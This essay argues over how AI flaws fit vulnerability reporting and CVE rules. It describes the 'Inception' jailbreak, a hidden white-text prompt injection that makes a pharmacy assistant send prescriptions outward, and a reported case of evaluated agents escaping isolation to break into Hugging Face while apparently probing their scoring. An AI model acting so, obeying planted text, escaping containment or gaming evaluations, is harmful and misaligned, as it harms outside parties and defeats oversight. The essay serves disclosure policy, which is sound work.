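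None of the three argues that developers should refuse reports of bad model behavior. That conclusion requires the added premise that a program which accepts every kind of flaw will end up calling them all vulnerabilities. There is some reason to worry about this, since Fortune's *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (2025) listed misinformation and hallucinations among the "security issues" that testers look for. But people were applying the word "vulnerability" to more kinds of flaws even without broad-scope programs. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations from its policy on CVE identifiers, but calls the excluded category "AI model safety vulnerabilities".

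### Open WebUI's rule

Open WebUI is an application that organizations can install to give people a chat interface to language models. Its developers don't control how those models behave, so they need to separate the models' faults from their own. According to Open WebUI's *LLM Output Unpredictability*, if the only reported effect is that the model produced something undesirable, the developers treat the behavior as inherent to language models and don't accept the report as a vulnerability. This covers jailbreaks, made-up facts and unsafe recommendations.

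Open WebUI's developers accept the report once the model's output leads to a concrete fault in the application's own code or controls. For example, a crafted message might make the model run code through the application or bypass a check on which files a user may open. In such cases, the model only triggers the fault, and the developers can repair it.

This rule lets a reporter use a jailbreak as a step in an attack, which a blanket exclusion of jailbreaks would not. It also suits the developers, who can't make somebody else's model truthful by changing their own application. It would be a poor rule for a company that trains its own model, because nobody else could act on the reports it rejected.

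The rule is least clear when a model can take actions. Open WebUI also excludes cases in which someone prompts the model "to misuse a capability it was already allowed to use", but an assistant with permission to read a person's files and send messages could do considerable harm without exceeding that permission.

### One phrase wider

Critics can find some support in the proposals' wording. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw in almost the same terms that CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* uses to define a vulnerability.

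| Term | Who defines it | What the conditions allow or lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | CERT/CC | Violation of an explicit or implicit security policy |
| Flaw | Longpre and colleagues | Violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects |
| Hazard | Longpre and colleagues | An incident |
| Vulnerability | Longpre and colleagues | An incident |

The definitions from CERT/CC and from Longpre and colleagues both cover "conditions or behaviors" and accept an unwritten policy. For CERT/CC, the policy must concern security, while Longpre and colleagues add safety and "other undesirable effects", which could include almost anything a user dislikes. Cattell and colleagues widen the idea differently, by judging behavior against the model card.

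The last two rows are the most awkward for supporters of flaw reporting. Longpre and colleagues define both a hazard and a vulnerability as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". The only difference they give is that safety engineers tend to use the first term and security professionals the second. Since they count any real-world harm as an incident, the pharmacy chatbot's bad advice about two drugs literally meets their definition of a vulnerability. This is the loss of meaning that critics fear, although it occurs in a paper's glossary and would be easy to correct.

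CERT/CC's definition doesn't clearly exclude flaws in what a model says, because a developer can have an unwritten security policy about what its model may say. CERT/CC has itself used the word "vulnerability" for jailbreaks. Its formal vulnerability note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two methods that worked on several companies' chatbots with almost the same wording. One, called "Inception", involved asking the chatbot to imagine a fictional scene and then a second scene inside it, and affected products from eight companies. CERT/CC called the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but thought their reach across so many products increased the risk.

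DeepSeek, one of the eight, replied that this was a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability", but promised to keep improving its safeguards. This suggests that a company can reject the label and still act on the report. The note lists no statements from the six other companies in its vendor section, so it is little evidence of whether the label made anyone respond faster.

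### Separate names and separate queues

Supporters can answer most of this objection by keeping the current meaning of "vulnerability" and tracking other flaws separately. Cattell and colleagues propose a parallel catalog, Common Flaws and Exposures, with its own identifiers. A biased hiring model would get a flaw number, and the CVE list would keep its present meaning. Jailbreaks may also get a separate severity scale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic explicitly modeled its draft scale on CVSS, so security teams would recognize the method without confusing the two sets of scores.

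The alternative is to put machine-learning flaws into the existing system. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021), several of them from CERT/CC, used a thought experiment to explore what would have to change if such flaws received CVE identifiers. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues for modernizing how companies share vulnerabilities, because some attacks on models fall outside the usual categories. This gap is real, although a security vendor has an obvious interest in a wider market for security.

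Supporters of a separate catalog should admit that flaw numbers would start without the scanners, repair schedules and contracts that companies have built around CVE numbers. Cattell and colleagues note that the standard lists of weaknesses and severity scores arrived years after the CVE system started in 1999. Until flaw numbers had similar support, companies could ignore them more easily than they can ignore CVEs.

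Separate names also work only if reports reach the right people. FLARE-AI first sorts reports by the reporter's own answers, and one of its questions is "Could this flaw be used by someone with bad intent?" The pharmacy customer whose chatbot leaks prescriptions would correctly answer yes. But a propagandist could use a chatbot that slants its summaries, and a swindler could use one that praises bad business plans, so an imaginative reporter could answer yes about nearly any flaw. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, by the developer who writes as defnull, makes the same complaint about software, arguing that a pencil is not at fault when someone uses it as a weapon.

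Suppose a program's form asks about bad intent, and 20 of the 1,000 reports it receives describe real security problems. If 90% of the reporters with a security problem answer yes, and so do 30% of the others, the security team gets 312 reports, of which only 18 (about 6%) describe real security problems. The form could instead ask whether the system revealed data or took an action that the person using it had no right to. If 90% of the reporters with a security problem still answered yes, but only 5% of the others did, the team would get 67 reports, and 18 (about 27%) would describe real security problems. The rates are invented, but they show how much the question's wording can affect the share of real security problems among the reports the team gets. A question about rights and access follows CERT/CC's idea of a security policy much more closely than one about bad intent.

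Either way, two real security reports would go to the wrong queue. Reporters also have a reason to exaggerate, as the curl project found when people reported ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. The reporter's answers should therefore decide only who reads the report first, and any reader should be able to move it to another queue.

Routing based on reporters' answers can protect the formal vulnerability label even if misrouted reports take up the security team's time. A reporter who ticks the wrong box can't add an entry to the CVE list, because an authorized organization has to determine that a vulnerability exists before an identifier is issued.

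### When the narrow term becomes an excuse

Security researchers have the opposite worry, that a company can avoid its duties by describing a security problem as model behavior.

The CVE rules usually give the maker of a product the first chance to decide whether a report describes a vulnerability. If the problem is already public and the maker refuses or stays silent for 72 hours, a higher body in the program must decide for itself. If the problem isn't public and the maker decides that no vulnerability exists, the reporter has to go through a dispute process. A reporter with a private finding is therefore in a weaker position than one who has published, which gives reporters a reason to publish even though the system depends on discretion.

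Disputes over what counts as a security vulnerability predate chatbots. In *Definition of a Security Vulnerability*, Microsoft explained that a way around the Windows consent prompt didn't qualify because Microsoft didn't regard the prompt as a security boundary. A user who relied on the prompt might have disagreed. Microsoft also said the definition was for deciding when to issue a security update, and admitted that it sometimes issued updates for problems outside the definition. A narrow definition does little harm when a company applies it this flexibly.

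Demanding proof of impact can also be unfair to reporters. Pen Test Partners couldn't establish whether invented conversation numbers exposed other Eurostar customers' chats, because testing access to other people's data would have been out of scope. mldangelo is right that the testers hadn't shown a serious vulnerability. But only Eurostar could safely check, and a company that dismissed every unproven report of this kind wouldn't learn whether its customers' chats were exposed.

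Under OpenAI's policy, even an accepted vulnerability may not get a CVE identifier. The company generally assigns identifiers for problems in software it distributes but not for problems on its own servers. A leak in ChatGPT's hosted service could therefore meet every definition of a vulnerability and still be missing from the CVE list. A public record of flaws is more useful because the CVE list already leaves out much of what goes wrong in hosted AI products.

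### A document with hidden instructions

Both worries apply to prompt injection. For example, a pharmacist asks an AI assistant to summarize a price list that a supplier emailed. The assistant can search the pharmacy's records and send messages. The price list contains white text on a white background, with instructions to look up a certain customer's prescriptions and send them to an outside address. The model treats this text as a command and follows it, and the pharmacist sees only an ordinary summary.

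No code has failed in the usual sense. The pharmacist was entitled to read the records, the assistant was acting for the pharmacist, and the messaging tool sent what the model gave it. A vendor could classify this as model behavior. Open WebUI's rule could be read as treating it either as misuse of a permitted capability or as an injection that leads to data access through the application.

The more convincing answer is to judge a flaw by its result. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* describes this outcome-oriented view, in which a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability "regardless of whether it exploits an SQL or an LLM injection". (SQL injection is a long-established attack in which text typed into a web form becomes a command to a database.) The stranger who wrote the document obtained prescriptions they had no right to, which violates any sensible security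 policy. NVIDIA would probably agree that this is a vulnerability, but would place it in the assistant rather than the model. The quickest remedies are also in the assistant, such as stopping it from opening patient records while it reads a stranger's document.

The institutions that maintain the lists are moving in this direction. *CWE 1427*, from Luxembourg's computer incident response center (CIRCL), shows that the standard catalog of software weaknesses files prompt injection under command injection, an old and undisputed category. Minutes from the CVE Board describe a working group's draft playbook on when AI problems should get identifiers. The group thinks most of these problems arise in applications, not in models. According to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*, its early view was that an injection that only gets past a detector generally shouldn't receive a CVE, while one that exposes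 personal data could.

In practice, the CVE list already contains borderline AI problems. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists 29 vulnerabilities in the prompt-injection category, and the most recent, from November 2026, concerns a chat assistant that reveals its hidden system prompt. mldangelo had dismissed that kind of finding in the Eurostar case, arguing that Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts voluntarily. Both judgments could be right, because whether a system prompt is sensitive depends on what its author put in it.

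The same document could reveal a security vulnerability or another kind of flaw, depending on its hidden text. If the text only made the assistant write a rude summary, nobody's access would have changed, and the report would belong with the other flaws. The attack on the prescriptions calls for two reports, because after the assistant is patched, the model is still just as likely to follow hidden text. The assistant's vendor needs a vulnerability report so that it can restrict the tools. The model's developer needs a flaw report with measurements of how often the model follows hidden text, which it can use in training and share with other companies that build assistants on the same model.

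### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, concluded in an August investigation that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

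The event was an incident under any definition, and it plainly involved security. The vulnerability is harder to identify, because several things had to go wrong and different people would have to fix them.

| What went wrong | Best description | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents found a way into Hugging Face's systems | Security vulnerability | Hugging Face |
| The agents reached outside networks despite their isolation | Security vulnerability in the test environment | OpenAI's security staff |
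| The agents attacked a company outside the exercise | Flaw in the model's behavior | OpenAI's training and safety staff |

The first two rows would be familiar to any security team. Neither would necessarily lead to a CVE, because the rules advise against assigning identifiers to products that were never publicly available, which presumably includes a private test environment.

The third row doesn't fit the narrow term "vulnerability". No attacker exploited the agents' willingness to attack an outsider, and repairing Hugging Face's systems wouldn't change it. Under a strict reading of the term, a report about that willingness would go to whatever channel handles jailbreaks and hallucinations. If someone had noticed the same tendency in a harmless simulation in June, the evidence would have looked like another odd transcript with no demonstrated impact on security.

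The case is therefore an argument against any rule that sends behavior reports to people who never speak to the security team. A program could still file the agents' behavior as a flaw rather than a vulnerability, link it to the two security reports, and alert the security staff because of what the model was able to do. FLARE-AI's first question, whether harm has already occurred, would be of limited help here because the report would have been most valuable before any harm occurred.
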